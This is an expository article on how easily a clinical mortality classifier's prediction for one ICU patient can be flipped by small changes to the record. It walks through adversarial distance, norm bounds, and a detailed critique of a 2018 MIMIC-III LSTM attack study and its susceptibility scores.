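# Measuring how easily a clinical time-series classifier's prediction for one patient can be flipped

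## How a classifier reads a patient record, and what it takes to change its prediction

A clinical time-series classifier is a program that uses a patient's measurements over hours or days to assign the patient to a class, such as "will survive this hospital stay" or "will die during it". Developers usually judge such a program by its average performance over many patients. A smaller body of research measures how much one patient's record would have to change to flip the prediction. If a slightly different sodium reading is enough, a clinician may want to know that before acting on the prediction. The idea comes from work on image classifiers in 2013. In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Sun, Tang and colleagues applied it to intensive-care records, changing each patient's record until the prediction flipped.

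### The record as a grid

Sun and colleagues took their records from MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified patients treated in the critical care units of a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. For each patient they kept six vital signs, such as heart rate and temperature, and thirteen laboratory results, such as sodium, creatinine and lactate, at 48 hourly steps. Each record is therefore a grid of 19 measurements by 48 hours, or 912 values. They rescaled each measurement so that its lowest value anywhere in the data became 0 and its highest became 1. A change of 0.1 is thus a tenth of that measurement's range across all patients, which may matter much more clinically for some measurements than for others.

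Many of the 912 values are not measurements. Laboratories do not test blood every hour, so the group filled gaps with the patient's average. It also replaced most outliers with the previous value. It cut longer stays to their last 48 hours and padded the start of shorter ones with a filler value. Since the median record covered 32 hours, at least half of the grids contain filler.

### From the grid to a label

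The classifier in the 2018 study is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that works through the grid one hour at a time and carries a memory forward. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, write out the standard update. From the new column of measurements and its own previous output, the network computes an input gate i, a forget gate f and an output gate o, all with entries between 0 and 1, and a candidate g with entries between −1 and 1. It then updates the memory c and the output h, entry by entry:

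c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × g(t)

h(t) = o(t) × tanh(c(t))

Each hour, the forget gate sets how much of the old memory is kept, the input gate sets how much new information is added, and the output gate sets how much of the memory is output. Because the old memory is multiplied by the forget gate's value every hour, early measurements tend to fade. If that value stays at 0.9, less than 1% of what hour 1 added to the memory remains at hour 48.

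After the last hour, the 128 numbers in h pass through a layer of 32 units and then a layer of two, which gives one score for survival and one for death. The predicted probabilities depend only on z, the death score minus the survival score. Softmax converts z into a probability of death, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so z = 0 gives 0.5 and z = −0.6 gives about 0.35. The predicted label is "death" when this probability exceeds a threshold, 0.5 by default.

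Whether a prediction flips depends on the chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, the prediction for the patient with z = −0.6 changes from survival to death without any change in the record or the network. An output of 0.5 does not necessarily mean an even chance of dying. Sun and colleagues trained on equal numbers of deaths and survivors, although only 11.1% of their patients died. If the network's probabilities are right for the balanced mix, Bayes' rule converts an output of 0.5 into a risk of about 11% among the actual patients. This is consistent with the precision they report, which is that 41% of the patients labelled as dying died.

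### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

The decision boundary is the set of possible records at which the classifier switches label, here those with z = 0. An adversarial example is a slightly altered record that the classifier labels differently from the original. The perturbation is the difference between the two grids, and an attack is any algorithm that searches for a perturbation that changes the label, whether or not anyone intends harm.

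Calling a change to a record "slight" requires a way to measure its size, and four measures are common. For example, an altered record might differ from the original by 0.2 in the last sodium value and by 0.1 in each of the last two creatinine values.

- L0 counts the changed values: 3.
- L1 adds up the absolute changes: 0.4.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01: about 0.245.
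- L∞ is the largest single change: 0.2.

In clinical terms, a change with a small L0 size corresponds to a few wrong entries, such as a mistyped result, while a change with a small L∞ size corresponds to slight imprecision that may affect every value at once. A record can be fragile to one kind of error but not the other.

### The smallest change, and why attacks only approximate it

Once a size measure is chosen, the exact problem is to find the smallest perturbation that changes the label and keeps every value between 0 and 1. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) poses this problem for images, using the L2 norm. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) call the size of the smallest perturbation the classifier's robustness at that input.

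In practice, most attacks search for the smallest change by replacing the strict requirement that the prediction flip with a penalty. They minimise a constant c times the size of the change, plus a loss that falls as the classifier moves towards the other label, and they try different values of c. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) attributes this substitution to the difficulty of the original problem. The penalty method would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with no separate low points. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the search may stop at a low point that is not the lowest.

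No known search method removes this difficulty in general. The best-studied case is the ReLU network, whose units output either zero or their input unchanged. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) proves that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given size is NP-complete for these networks, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in reasonable time as the network grows. Proving that none exists is coNP-complete. Running a proposed adversarial example through the classifier once is enough to check it, but nobody knows a comparably short way to check that none exists.

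It is also hard to approximate the size of the smallest change that flips a prediction with guaranteed accuracy. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation of the smallest L1 change within a factor of 0.99 times the natural logarithm of the number of units, unless P = NP.

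Exact solvers exist. *FormuEvo* (2026) states the L1 problem as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. Such programs typically use a 0 or a 1 to represent whether each unit is off or on. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of units that could be either off or on under the permitted changes, as *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes of one such solver. According to Weng and colleagues, an earlier exact method could take a few hours to analyse one example on a network with 300 hidden units and five inputs, compared with the 912 inputs in a patient grid.

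These theorems are about ReLU networks, so they do not directly cover LSTMs, but an LSTM's multiplied gates make the smallest change that flips a prediction even harder to compute exactly. Researchers can instead bound its size from above and below. Any successful attack gives an upper bound, because it shows that a change of that size is enough. A certification method gives a lower bound, a size below which no change can flip the label. For LSTMs, the two bounds are far apart. Ko and colleagues tested LSTMs with 32 hidden nodes on handwritten digits fed in over several steps. With 4 steps, the average certified L∞ bound was 0.0202 and the average attack distance was 0.2546, about 13 times as large. With 14 steps, they were 0.0099 and 0.3148, a difference of about 32 times.

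Much of that gap probably lies on the certification side. Certification methods bound each curved function in the network with straight lines or flat planes above and below it, and any looseness in the bounds at one step carries into the next. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, describe how this looseness accumulates until the method fails to certify inputs that are in fact robust. They split the worst intervals and bound each half separately, which helps but takes time. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, fitted tighter planes around the products of LSTM gates and clearly outperformed earlier methods on digits. But the share of inputs they could verify fell from 83% to 53% when the sequence went from 4 steps to 7, and a patient record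 has 48 steps.

So a study of patient records can report the adversarial distance, which is the size of the smallest label-changing perturbation its attack has found. The true minimum may be smaller by an unknown amount. A short distance proves that the prediction is fragile, but a long one doesn't prove that it is robust, because the attack may have been weak.

### A case with an exact answer

If the classifier is linear, the whole problem fits on paper. Take an invented model with two scaled measurements, creatinine with weight 2 and lactate with weight 1, and let the score be z = 2 × creatinine + lactate − 1.6. A patient with creatinine 0.3 and lactate 0.4 has z = −0.6, a prediction of survival. To reach the boundary, twice the change in creatinine plus the change in lactate must come to 0.6. (To cross it takes a hair more, which the figures ignore.)

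| Size measure | Change in creatinine | Change in lactate | Smallest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | +0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| L2 | +0.24 | +0.12 | 0.268 |
| L∞ | +0.20 | +0.20 | 0.20 |

The smallest L1 change that flips the prediction alters only the measurement with the largest weight, since each unit of change there moves the score most. L∞ counts only the largest change, so the smallest L∞ change moves both measurements by the same amount. The smallest L2 change is divided between them in proportion to their weights. L0 counts how many measurements change, and its minimum is 1 because changing creatinine alone can flip the prediction.

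The general rule follows from Hölder's inequality. Write the score as f(x) = w·x + b, with weights w, and let δ be the perturbation. The score must move by |f(x)|, and the inequality limits how far a perturbation of given size can move it:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖q × ‖δ‖p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Therefore, no perturbation smaller than |f(x)| / ‖w‖q can reach the boundary, and the table shows that one of exactly this size can. This minimum is the score's distance from the boundary divided by the "dual" norm of the weights. For L1, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight, so the minimum is 0.6/2 = 0.3. For L2, it is the Euclidean length of the weights, which gives 0.6/√5 ≈ 0.268, and for L∞ it is the sum of their absolute values, which gives 0.6/3 = 0.2.

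When a linear classifier has many inputs, small changes to all of them can add up to flip its label. If each of the 912 values in a patient grid has a weight of 0.05 and the score is 0.6 from the boundary, the weights sum to 45.6, so shifting every value by about 0.013, just over 1% of its range, flips the label. The L1 distance is 12, so someone changing as few values as possible would still have to move twelve of them across their entire range. Tiny changes can therefore flip linear classifiers as well as deep networks, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) also argues.

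### When the distance adds something to the score

Only the numerator of the formula depends on the patient, because the weights, and therefore their dual norm, are the same for everyone. In a linear model without range limits, the adversarial distance therefore ranks patients by how far their scores lie from the threshold. For a logistic regression of this kind, the predicted probabilities already show which patients are closer to a flip, and running an attack adds nothing to that ranking. A study that proposes adversarial distance as a warning sign for individual patients should compare it with the predicted probability, which the model already provides.

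When measurements have range limits, a patient whose score is nearer the boundary can need a larger change to flip the prediction. Suppose a second patient in the two-measurement model has creatinine 0.025 and lactate already at its ceiling of 1. The score is −0.55, slightly nearer the boundary than the first patient's −0.6. But lactate can rise no further, so creatinine alone must rise by 0.275, whereas the first patient needs a change of only 0.2 in L∞. Filler has a similar effect if an attack leaves it unchanged, because a patient with 32 hours of data then has 608 values that can be changed instead of 912.

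When a classifier is nonlinear, two patients with the same score can be at different distances from the decision boundary, because the slope of the score differs from one record to the next. DeepFool, an attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, accounts for this by treating the classifier as linear around the current input. It uses the local slopes as weights to calculate the smallest change that would reach the boundary, applies that change, and repeats until the label changes. It then increases the total change by 2% to get across the boundary. Near the boundary, the distance is roughly the score divided by the dual norm of the local slopes, so if two patients have equal scores, the prediction is easier to flip for the one whose score changes more steeply.

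The method is greedy, so it may not find the true minimum, and the choice of attack can greatly change the result. On one digit classifier, DeepFool's average perturbation was a fifth as large as that of the single-step fast gradient sign method. Comparing distances between patients may reveal something about them, but differences between studies may only reflect which attacks they used.

### Wrong, uncertain, and easy to flip

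A prediction is wrong if its label does not match what happened to the patient, so examining the classifier alone cannot show whether it is wrong.

Uncertainty is how much the available information leaves undetermined. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even for an ideal model because patients with identical records can have different outcomes, from epistemic uncertainty, which arises because the learned model differs from the ideal one. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, score uncertainty separately from error and most want to avoid confident mistakes. They measure how often the model is correct when it is certain, and how often it is uncertain when it is incorrect.

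A prediction is easy to flip if a small change to the record changes the label. In a linear model, the predictions that are easiest to flip are those with a probability near the threshold. In an LSTM, a prediction far from the threshold can be easier to flip than one close to it. For example, one patient might have z = 4, a 98% probability of death, at a place where the absolute slopes sum to 100, which gives a linear estimate of 0.04 for the L∞ distance. Another might have z = −0.6, a 35% probability, where the slopes sum to 3, which gives an estimate of 0.2. By this estimate, flipping the more confident prediction takes a change one-fifth as large. A confident prediction that is very hard to flip can also be wrong, as when the model predicts survival for a patient with steady readings who then dies of a sudden clot.

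Detavernier and De Bock study robustness quantification, a close relative of adversarial distance that measures how much uncertainty a prediction could withstand before changing, regardless of how much there actually is. They perturb the model's probabilities rather than the patient's data. One of their measures depends only on the gap between the joint probabilities of the two most likely classes, where a joint probability is the probability of the class and the record occurring together. This gap equals the ordinary margin of confidence multiplied by the probability of the record, so if two predictions are equally confident, the one for the rarer record is more fragile. On benchmark datasets, the measure could separate reliable predictions from unreliable ones better than uncertainty measures did, and combining the two kinds of measure could do better still. Those results are for small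 tables of discrete features and for perturbed models, so whether easily flipped patient records also tend to be the misclassified ones has to be tested on patients whose outcomes are known.

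## The 2018 MIMIC-III study, changing one patient's record until the prediction flips

At KDD 2018, a data-mining conference, Sun and colleagues presented a way to screen medical records using adversarial examples, which most research treats as a security problem. If a small change to one patient's record flips the model's prediction, the changed measurements are worth checking, because an error in them could mislead whoever relies on the model. The method needs access to the network's internals (white-box access) because it follows the slopes of the network's scores.

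### The patients and the classifier

The study uses 37,559 records, 4,153 of them from patients who died. The group split the records into five parts and ran five rounds, each time training the network on four parts and testing it on the remaining one. To balance the training data, they discarded most of the survivors' records.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) averaged 0.909 over the five tests. Given one randomly chosen patient who died and one who survived, the network assigns the higher risk to the one who died about 91% of the time. Average recall was 0.81, so the network correctly predicted 81% of the deaths, at the precision of 0.41 given earlier. For the whole data set, these averages imply roughly the following counts.

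| | Died | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Network predicts death | 3,350 | 4,820 |
| Network predicts survival | 800 | 28,580 |

About 15% of the network's predictions are wrong. Fewer than 3% of its predictions of survival are wrong, compared with 59% of its predictions of death. The group attacked only the records that the network had classified correctly, so these errors determined which records were left out.

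### Why change only a few values

An attack that can change all 912 values can usually flip a prediction by changing each one slightly. Sun and colleagues did not want such an attack, partly because changes spread over the whole grid do not single out any particular measurement. They also worried that it would alter the medical meaning of the record. Their example is an attack that adds hypertension and heart failure to the record of someone who never had either, so that the record describes a cardiovascular patient.

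That example involves diagnosis codes, which their own grid does not contain. With laboratory values, changing a single measurement can be less realistic than changing several together. Blood pH, carbon dioxide pressure (PaCO2) and bicarbonate depend on one another chemically, so raising PaCO2 alone can produce three readings that no patient could have at once. However, a faulty reading from one instrument would create the same mismatch, and the group wanted to find faulty readings.

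To keep the number of changed values small, the study penalised the L1 size of the change. Counting the changed values directly (L0) gives a search no gradient to follow, so L1 is the usual substitute. The linear example in the previous section shows why this works, since the smallest L1 change that flips the prediction alters only the value that affects the score most.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* introduced a more direct way to shorten the list of changed values, for images. The method runs an L2 attack, finds the pixel whose change contributes least to the flip, fixes that pixel at its original value, and attacks again with the remaining pixels. It stops when the attack fails. On handwritten digits it needed 16 changed pixels on average, while an earlier method that added pixels to a growing set needed 45 or more. Sun and colleagues did not use this approach.

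### The objective

For a given patient, the attack tries to minimise

max(gap, −κ) + λ × (L1 size of the change)

The gap is the network's score before softmax for the label it currently predicts, minus its score for the other label. For a patient predicted to survive, the gap equals −z in the notation of the previous section, so a patient with z = −0.6 has a gap of 0.6. The prediction flips when the gap falls below zero.

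The margin κ (kappa) sets how far past the boundary the search should go. With κ = 0.5, the first term keeps falling until the new label leads by 0.5, a probability of about 62%, while with κ = 0 it stops falling at the boundary. Sun and colleagues note that 0 is the common choice when the aim is a small change.

The penalty weight λ (lambda) sets how heavily the search is penalized for changing the record. A small λ lets the search change many values, while a large λ restricts it to the few that most affect the gap.

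### One round of the search

The search procedure, which the paper prints as Algorithm 1, is a version of iterative soft thresholding:

1. Start with a copy of the patient's record.
2. Compute how steeply the loss changes with each value, and move each value in the direction that lowers the loss, by a step size α times the slope.
3. Shrink each value's total change from the original by a threshold λ. If the change is no larger than the threshold, put the original value back.
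4. Run the classifier on the result. If the label has changed, stop. If not, return to step 2, unless the search has reached its iteration limit.

Suppose the threshold is 0.02, and after step 2 a creatinine value is 0.06 above its original and a sodium value is 0.01 above. Step 3 reduces the creatinine shift to 0.04 and returns sodium to its original value. Sodium stays there unless a single step moves it by more than 0.02, which is how the method keeps most of the record unchanged.

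The formula in the paper doesn't do this. It defines the shrinkage as max(a − λ, 0), and Algorithm 1 applies it to the record itself. Taken literally, that would lower every value in the grid by λ in every round, including values that the attack had no reason to touch. The L1 penalty calls for a two-sided rule centred on the original record. With x for the original value and v for the value after step 2, the rule is:

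- if v is more than λ above x, the new value is v − λ;
- if v is within λ of x, the new value is x;
- if v is more than λ below x, the new value is v + λ.

*EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) gives the rule in this form for its elastic-net attack on image classifiers. The 2018 study took its procedure from that attack. Four invented values illustrate the difference, again with a threshold of 0.02.

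| Value | Original | After the step | Two-sided rule | Formula as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Sodium | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Potassium | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Glucose | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The two agree on creatinine only because its value went up by more than the threshold. For potassium, which went down, the printed formula makes the change bigger. For glucose, it creates a change where there was none.

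This is most likely an error in the write-up, not in the experiments. The text next to the formula describes shrinking the deviation from the original record. The published example perturbations are mostly zeros, with some increases and some decreases, which the printed formula could not produce. Anyone reimplementing the method should use the two-sided rule.

Two smaller details of Algorithm 1 also matter for a reimplementation. It takes the slope of the whole objective, including the L1 term, although the shrinkage in step 3 already accounts for that term. The standard method takes the slope of the other term only. Algorithm 1 also has no step that limits values to a range, whereas Chen and colleagues cut every value back to between 0 and 1, so as printed it could push a measurement beyond any value in the data.

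### Stopping at the first flip

The search stops as soon as the predicted label changes. This saves computing time, but the change it finds is rarely the smallest one that would flip the prediction.

A linear example shows the drawback, because the right answer is known. Suppose z rises by 2 for each unit of creatinine and by one third for each unit of sodium, and the patient starts at z = −0.6. The smallest L1 change that reaches the boundary is then 0.30, all of it in creatinine. The results below show what the algorithm finds with a threshold of 0.02 and three step sizes.

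| Step size | Rounds until the flip | Change in creatinine | Change in sodium | L1 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | never flips | 0 | 0 | none found |
| 0.03 | 8 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.027 | 0.387 |

At a step size of 0.03, creatinine gains 0.06 and loses 0.02 in each round, a net gain of 0.04, and crosses the boundary in round 8 with a small overshoot. At 0.10, the search overshoots by 29%. Sodium also moves in one step by more than the shrinkage removes, so the perturbation changes two values when one would be enough. At 0.01, each step moves creatinine by exactly 0.02 and the shrinkage cancels it, so the record never changes and the search reaches its limit without flipping the prediction.

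All three rows use the same patient and model, but changing one attack setting makes the patient's prediction look either fairly easy to flip or impossible to flip. Halving the step size α also doubles the effective penalty on changes when the threshold stays fixed, because the rounds settle where they would with a penalty of λ/α per unit of change. Sun and colleagues report neither the step size nor the iteration limit, so readers can't work out from the paper how much of each distance is overshoot.

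A few more rounds would have removed most of the excess. The search with a step size of 0.10 stops with changes of 0.36 to creatinine and 0.027 to sodium. With κ = 0, the first term of the objective is flat once the label has changed, so only the shrinkage still acts. One more round would reduce the changes to 0.34 and 0.007, and a second would reduce them to 0.32 and zero, with the label still flipped. The L1 size would fall from 0.387 to 0.32. Minimising the published objective further would therefore move the record back towards the original, but the stopping rule ends the search just before that can begin.

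The stopping rule also makes κ irrelevant, because the search ends as soon as the label changes. Until then the gap is positive, so max(gap, −κ) equals the gap whatever κ is.

Other attacks keep searching after the first flip. The elastic-net attack of Chen and colleagues runs 1,000 rounds whether or not the label has changed, and repeats this for nine different weights on the label term, chosen by binary search. It keeps the successful record with the smallest distortion across all nine runs. The Carlini–Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also searches over the weight. In the experiments that compared versions of it, the search took 20 steps of 10,000 rounds each. The attack can also restart from random points around the original, no further away than the closest adversarial example so far, in case the first run ended in a poor local minimum.

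Sun and colleagues divide attacks into iterative ones, which keep adding to a perturbation until some condition holds, and optimisation-based ones, which they consider stronger. They class their own attack as optimisation-based. It does minimise an objective, but with this stopping rule it behaves much like an iterative attack.

They partly make up for this by running the attack on each patient at several values of λ, which plays a similar role to the search over weights. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the attack on handwritten digits rarely succeeded when the label term's weight was below 0.1. Above 1, it always succeeded but found larger changes, because the early steps moved towards the other label regardless of distance. The smallest weight that worked gave a result within 5% of the best weight's for 70% of images, and within 30% for 98%.

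In the 2018 study, λ weights the size of the change, so the attack fails when λ is too large rather than too small. As with the step size of 0.01, if no value's first step exceeds the threshold, the record stays the same in the first round and every later one. Sun and colleagues found that a very large penalty left the records unchanged and the attack failed, although most attacks at the penalties they tried succeeded. Such a failure does not indicate how robust the patient's prediction is. As printed, Algorithm 1 also returns the current record when it reaches its iteration limit, so the user has to check separately whether the label changed.

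### Choosing among the candidates

Each value of λ that produces a flip gives one candidate record for the patient. To choose among them, the group defined the perturbation distance score:

D = √(MAP² + 2 × PP²)

MAP is the largest single change (the L∞ size). PP is the share of the record's values that changed (the L0 size divided by 912). The group chose the weight of 2 because they cared more about changing few values than about keeping each change small. The candidate with the lowest D becomes the patient's adversarial example.

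Three invented candidates for one patient show how the score behaves. The last column gives what the L1 size would be if every changed value moved by the full amount.

| Values changed | Largest change | MAP² | 2 × PP² | D | L1 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.0018 | 0.156 | 4.05 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.0900 | 0.0001 | 0.300 | 1.50 |
| 200 | 0.06 | 0.0036 | 0.0962 | 0.316 | 12.00 |

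D selects the candidate with 27 changed values. The candidate with five changed values has a smaller total change, but its largest change doubles its score. The candidate with 200 has the smallest individual changes but ranks last because it alters 22% of the record.

For the candidates with 5 and 27 changed values, nearly all of D comes from the largest change. With 27 values changed by up to 0.15, the largest change accounts for 93% of the sum under the square root. Changing only one value, still by 0.15, would lower D only from 0.156 to 0.150. The two terms are equal when MAP is about 1.4 times PP, so at a largest change of 0.15, the term for the number of changed values becomes the larger one only after about 97 values have changed.

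The factor of 2 therefore encourages sparsity much less than the group intended. PP is a share of 912 values, so it is small, and squaring makes it smaller. With 27 changed values and a change size of 0.15, the weight would have to be about 26 for the two terms to count equally. In this study, the number of changes stays low mainly because of the L1 penalty during the search. The final choice then favours candidates with small individual changes, which tend to alter more values.

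The search and the choice also use different measures, since the search penalises the L1 size, which D leaves out. Moving 27 values by 0.15 each gives the same D as moving one value by 0.15 and the other 26 by 0.001. *EAD* shows how much the selection rule alone can change the result. On images of digits, with the same attack settings, choosing the successful image with the smallest L1 size gave an average L1 size of 14.1 and an average largest change of 0.77. When the rule also took the L2 size into account, the averages were 17.4 and 0.59.

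D also understates the share of data changed in shorter stays, because it divides by the full grid, including filler. In a record with 32 hours of data, 27 changed values are 4.4% of the values that are not filler, but D is 3%.

### Two patients

The paper shows the chosen perturbations for two randomly selected patients, one for a 0-to-1 attack, which changes the prediction from survival to death, and one for a 1-to-0 attack, which changes it from death to survival.

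For the patient whose prediction changed to death, the most susceptible measurements were PaCO2, creatinine and sodium. The attack raised PaCO2 and lowered the other two. For the patient whose prediction changed to survival, it moved all three in the opposite directions. In both cases, most of the grid was unchanged, and the changes clustered in the last hours, as expected given that an LSTM's memory of earlier inputs fades.

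Sun and colleagues found the reversal between the two patients intuitive, but the direction for creatinine is odd. High creatinine usually means that the kidneys are failing, so one would expect a rise to push the prediction towards death, but here a fall did. The network may have learned a real pattern, such as low creatinine in very ill patients with little muscle, or it may have learned a chance pattern in the data. The perturbation shows how the model's prediction responds to changes in this patient's record, and a clinician can't use it to tell whether the patient is getting better or worse.

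Sodium is odder still, because its effect depended on the hour, which a table of overall feature importance would not show. Too high a value pushed the prediction towards survival between hours 38 and 44, but towards death at hour 48. The network may be responding to the trend, since a low value followed by a high one looks like a rise.

For the same two patients, the paper also shows how the largest change varies with the number of changed places. The largest change has to be big when the attack changes only a few places. It drops quickly as more places change, then levels off. *EAD* found the same trade-off on digits, where a stronger L1 penalty cut the average L1 size from 22.6 to 13.6 but raised the largest change from 0.51 to 0.85. "The smallest change" for a patient is therefore a curve of trade-offs, and D corresponds to one point on it.

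Sun and colleagues conclude that small errors in creatinine, PaCO2 and sodium could seriously affect the mortality predictions for these two patients. This conclusion goes a bit further than the experiment supports, because of how they filled the gaps in the records. Suppose a patient had two sodium tests in 48 hours, and one read 0.10 too high on the rescaled range. The other 46 hours hold the average of the two results, so each would rise by 0.05. This single laboratory error would change 47 values, with an L1 size of 2.4. The attack, however, can change the sodium value at hour 41 alone, even if nobody drew blood then. To test real errors, one would have to alter the original results and then fill the gaps again.

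### The headline result

According to the paper, predictions for more than half of the patients could be flipped from 0 to 1 with every change smaller than 0.15. These flips changed an average of only 3% of a patient's record, or about 27 values. Flipping predictions from 1 to 0 was harder.

According to the paper's conclusion, the average change was below 0.02, but it is unclear which values this average covers. If it covers only the changed values, a typical perturbation totals at most about half a unit, and most of its 27 changes are very small. If it covers all 912 values, the figure adds no information, because changing 3% of them by at most 0.15 can't produce an average above 0.0045.

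A change of 0.15 in a rescaled measurement is at most 0.6 of its interquartile range, unless the filler value stretched the scale. The group removed outliers before rescaling, using a common rule that keeps values within 1.5 interquartile ranges of the middle half of the data. The full range is therefore at most four interquartile ranges wide. If the middle half of the sodium results lay between 136 and 142 mmol/L, for example, the change would be at most 3.6 mmol/L. That is small compared with the differences between patients, but it may not be small compared with the error of a sodium test. The study does not compare its perturbations with the known error of any measurement.

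If anything, the early stopping strengthens this result, because a better search could only find smaller changes. "More than half" is therefore a minimum for this network and these patients. RADAR, a later study that ran other attacks on MIMIC-III records, gives some idea of how much the choice of attack matters.

The distances for individual patients are less reliable. Overshoot, the step size and the set of λ values affect some patients' distances more than others. For example, the attack may overshoot much more when a patient's score rises steeply near the boundary than when it rises gently. If one patient's distance is 0.12 and another's is 0.14, this attack can't show which prediction is easier to flip.

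### A number for one patient

The paper's introduction describes a susceptibility score for each measurement at both the individual and the population level, but the formula that follows works only for a population. For each measurement and hour, it multiplies the largest change across patients by the share of patients in whom the attack changed that value. For a single patient, that share is either 0 or 1, so the score is just the size of the change. Together, one patient's scores map the perturbation, and their sum is its L1 norm.

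Sun and colleagues don't define a single number for how susceptible a patient's prediction is. The closest they come is D, which they use only to choose among candidates for the same patient. D could also be used to compare patients, but the ranking would depend heavily on choosing D over another measure. Suppose one patient's best candidate changes 27 values by 0.15 each, and another's changes five values by 0.30 each. The first patient's prediction is easier to flip according to D (0.156 against 0.300), but the second's is easier according to L0 or L1 size.

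### Only correct predictions

The group attacked only records that the network had classified correctly. This filter is common in research on images, where it makes sense because attacks often aim for a particular wrong label, which a misclassified image may already have. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* used the same filter in its tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, because the classifier's many errors would otherwise have made the attack look better than it was.

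That problem does not arise when there are only two labels and the attack always moves away from the current one. The 2018 objective starts from the network's predicted label, regardless of the patient's later outcome, so the algorithm works the same way on a wrong prediction, and the flip then corrects the error.

The filter is a serious limitation for clinical use because nobody knows whether a prediction is correct while the patient is still in hospital. A clinician could run the attack on any patient but would have nothing suitable to compare the result with, since the published distances come only from patients whose predictions turned out to be right.

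This matters more for patients predicted to die. By the rough counts above, the filter removes about 59% of them, so the 1-to-0 results describe only the minority whose predictions were correct. It removes fewer than 3% of the patients predicted to survive, so the 0-to-1 results describe that group fairly well.

The filter may also explain part of the difference between the two directions. The network usually gives higher scores to patients who die than to patients who survive, so the false alarms are probably closer to the boundary than the correct predictions of death. Leaving out the false alarms would make predictions of death look harder to flip than they are across all patients predicted to die.

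## The 2018 study's cohort scores for measurements and hours

To find out which measurements and hours matter across a whole group of patients, Sun and colleagues took one chosen adversarial example per patient and laid the perturbations on top of each other. For each cell of the grid, meaning one measurement at one hour, they then computed three summaries:

- The global maximum perturbation (GMP) is the largest absolute change in that cell in any patient.
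- The global average perturbation (GAP) is the mean absolute change across all patients, with a zero for each patient whose value stayed the same.
- The global perturbation probability (GPP) is the share of patients in whom the attack changed the value.

A cell's susceptibility score is GMP × GPP. A measurement's cumulative score is the sum of its scores over the 48 hours. The researchers calculated these scores separately for 0-to-1 and 1-to-0 attacks.

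The score, which is GPP times the largest change, is an upper limit on GAP, the average change across all patients. The paper instead explains it as an expectation of the maximum perturbation. GAP equals GPP times the average change among the patients whose value changed, so the score equals GAP only when all of those changes are the same size, and is otherwise larger.

### The rankings

The table lists the cumulative scores and ranks of nine of the 19 measurements, with each score's spread across the five test folds in brackets. The paper does not label the spread, but it is probably a standard deviation.

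| Measurement | 0-to-1 score | Rank | 1-to-0 score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 0.64 (0.13) | 1 | 1.48 (0.21) | 2 |
| PaCO2 | 0.61 (0.13) | 2 | 0.43 (0.39) | 9 |
| Bicarbonate | 0.57 (0.13) | 3 | 0.56 (0.27) | 4 |
| Glucose | 0.51 (0.12) | 4 | 0.13 (0.11) | 16 |
| Creatinine | 0.46 (0.15) | 5 | 1.95 (0.46) | 1 |
| Blood pH | 0.14 (0.12) | 12 | 0.54 (0.15) | 5 |
| Lactate | 0.08 (0.07) | 16 | 0.72 (0.33) | 3 |
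| Temperature | 0.05 (0.03) | 18 | 0.04 (0.02) | 19 |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 0.04 (0.03) | 19 | 0.47 (0.15) | 7 |

The order at the top of the 0-to-1 list is uncertain because sodium, PaCO2 and bicarbonate are only 0.03 to 0.04 apart and each has a spread of 0.13. In the other direction, creatinine and sodium score well above lactate, but PaCO2's ninth place is unreliable because its spread is almost as large as its score. The spread probably understates how much the scores would vary with new patients, because any two of the five networks were trained on mostly the same deaths.

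Lactate ranks third in one direction and sixteenth in the other, and glucose ranks fourth and sixteenth. This could not happen in a linear model without range limits, because an attack that minimises the L1 size would always change the measurement with the largest weight. The difference suggests that the network responds to lactate and glucose differently in patients it predicts will die than in patients it predicts will live.

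Measurements rank slightly differently by single-cell scores than by totals. In 0-to-1 attacks, the highest-scoring cells are PaCO2, albumin and glucose at the last hour, while sodium, respiratory rate and oxygen saturation tend to score higher at earlier hours. Sodium evidently leads the cumulative ranking because its scores add up over many hours.

### How one patient can set the score

Because GMP is a maximum, one unusual patient can determine it. Suppose a cohort has 100 patients, and the attack changes measurement A by 0.05 in 50 of them. It changes measurement B by 0.05 in nine patients and by 0.50 in one.

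| | GMP | GPP | GAP | Susceptibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement A | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.0250 | 0.025 |
| Measurement B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.0095 | 0.050 |

B's score is twice A's, although the attack changed A five times as often and the average change in A is more than twice as large. Without the one patient who needed a change of 0.50, B's score would fall from 0.050 to about 0.0045, and A would rank first by a wide margin.

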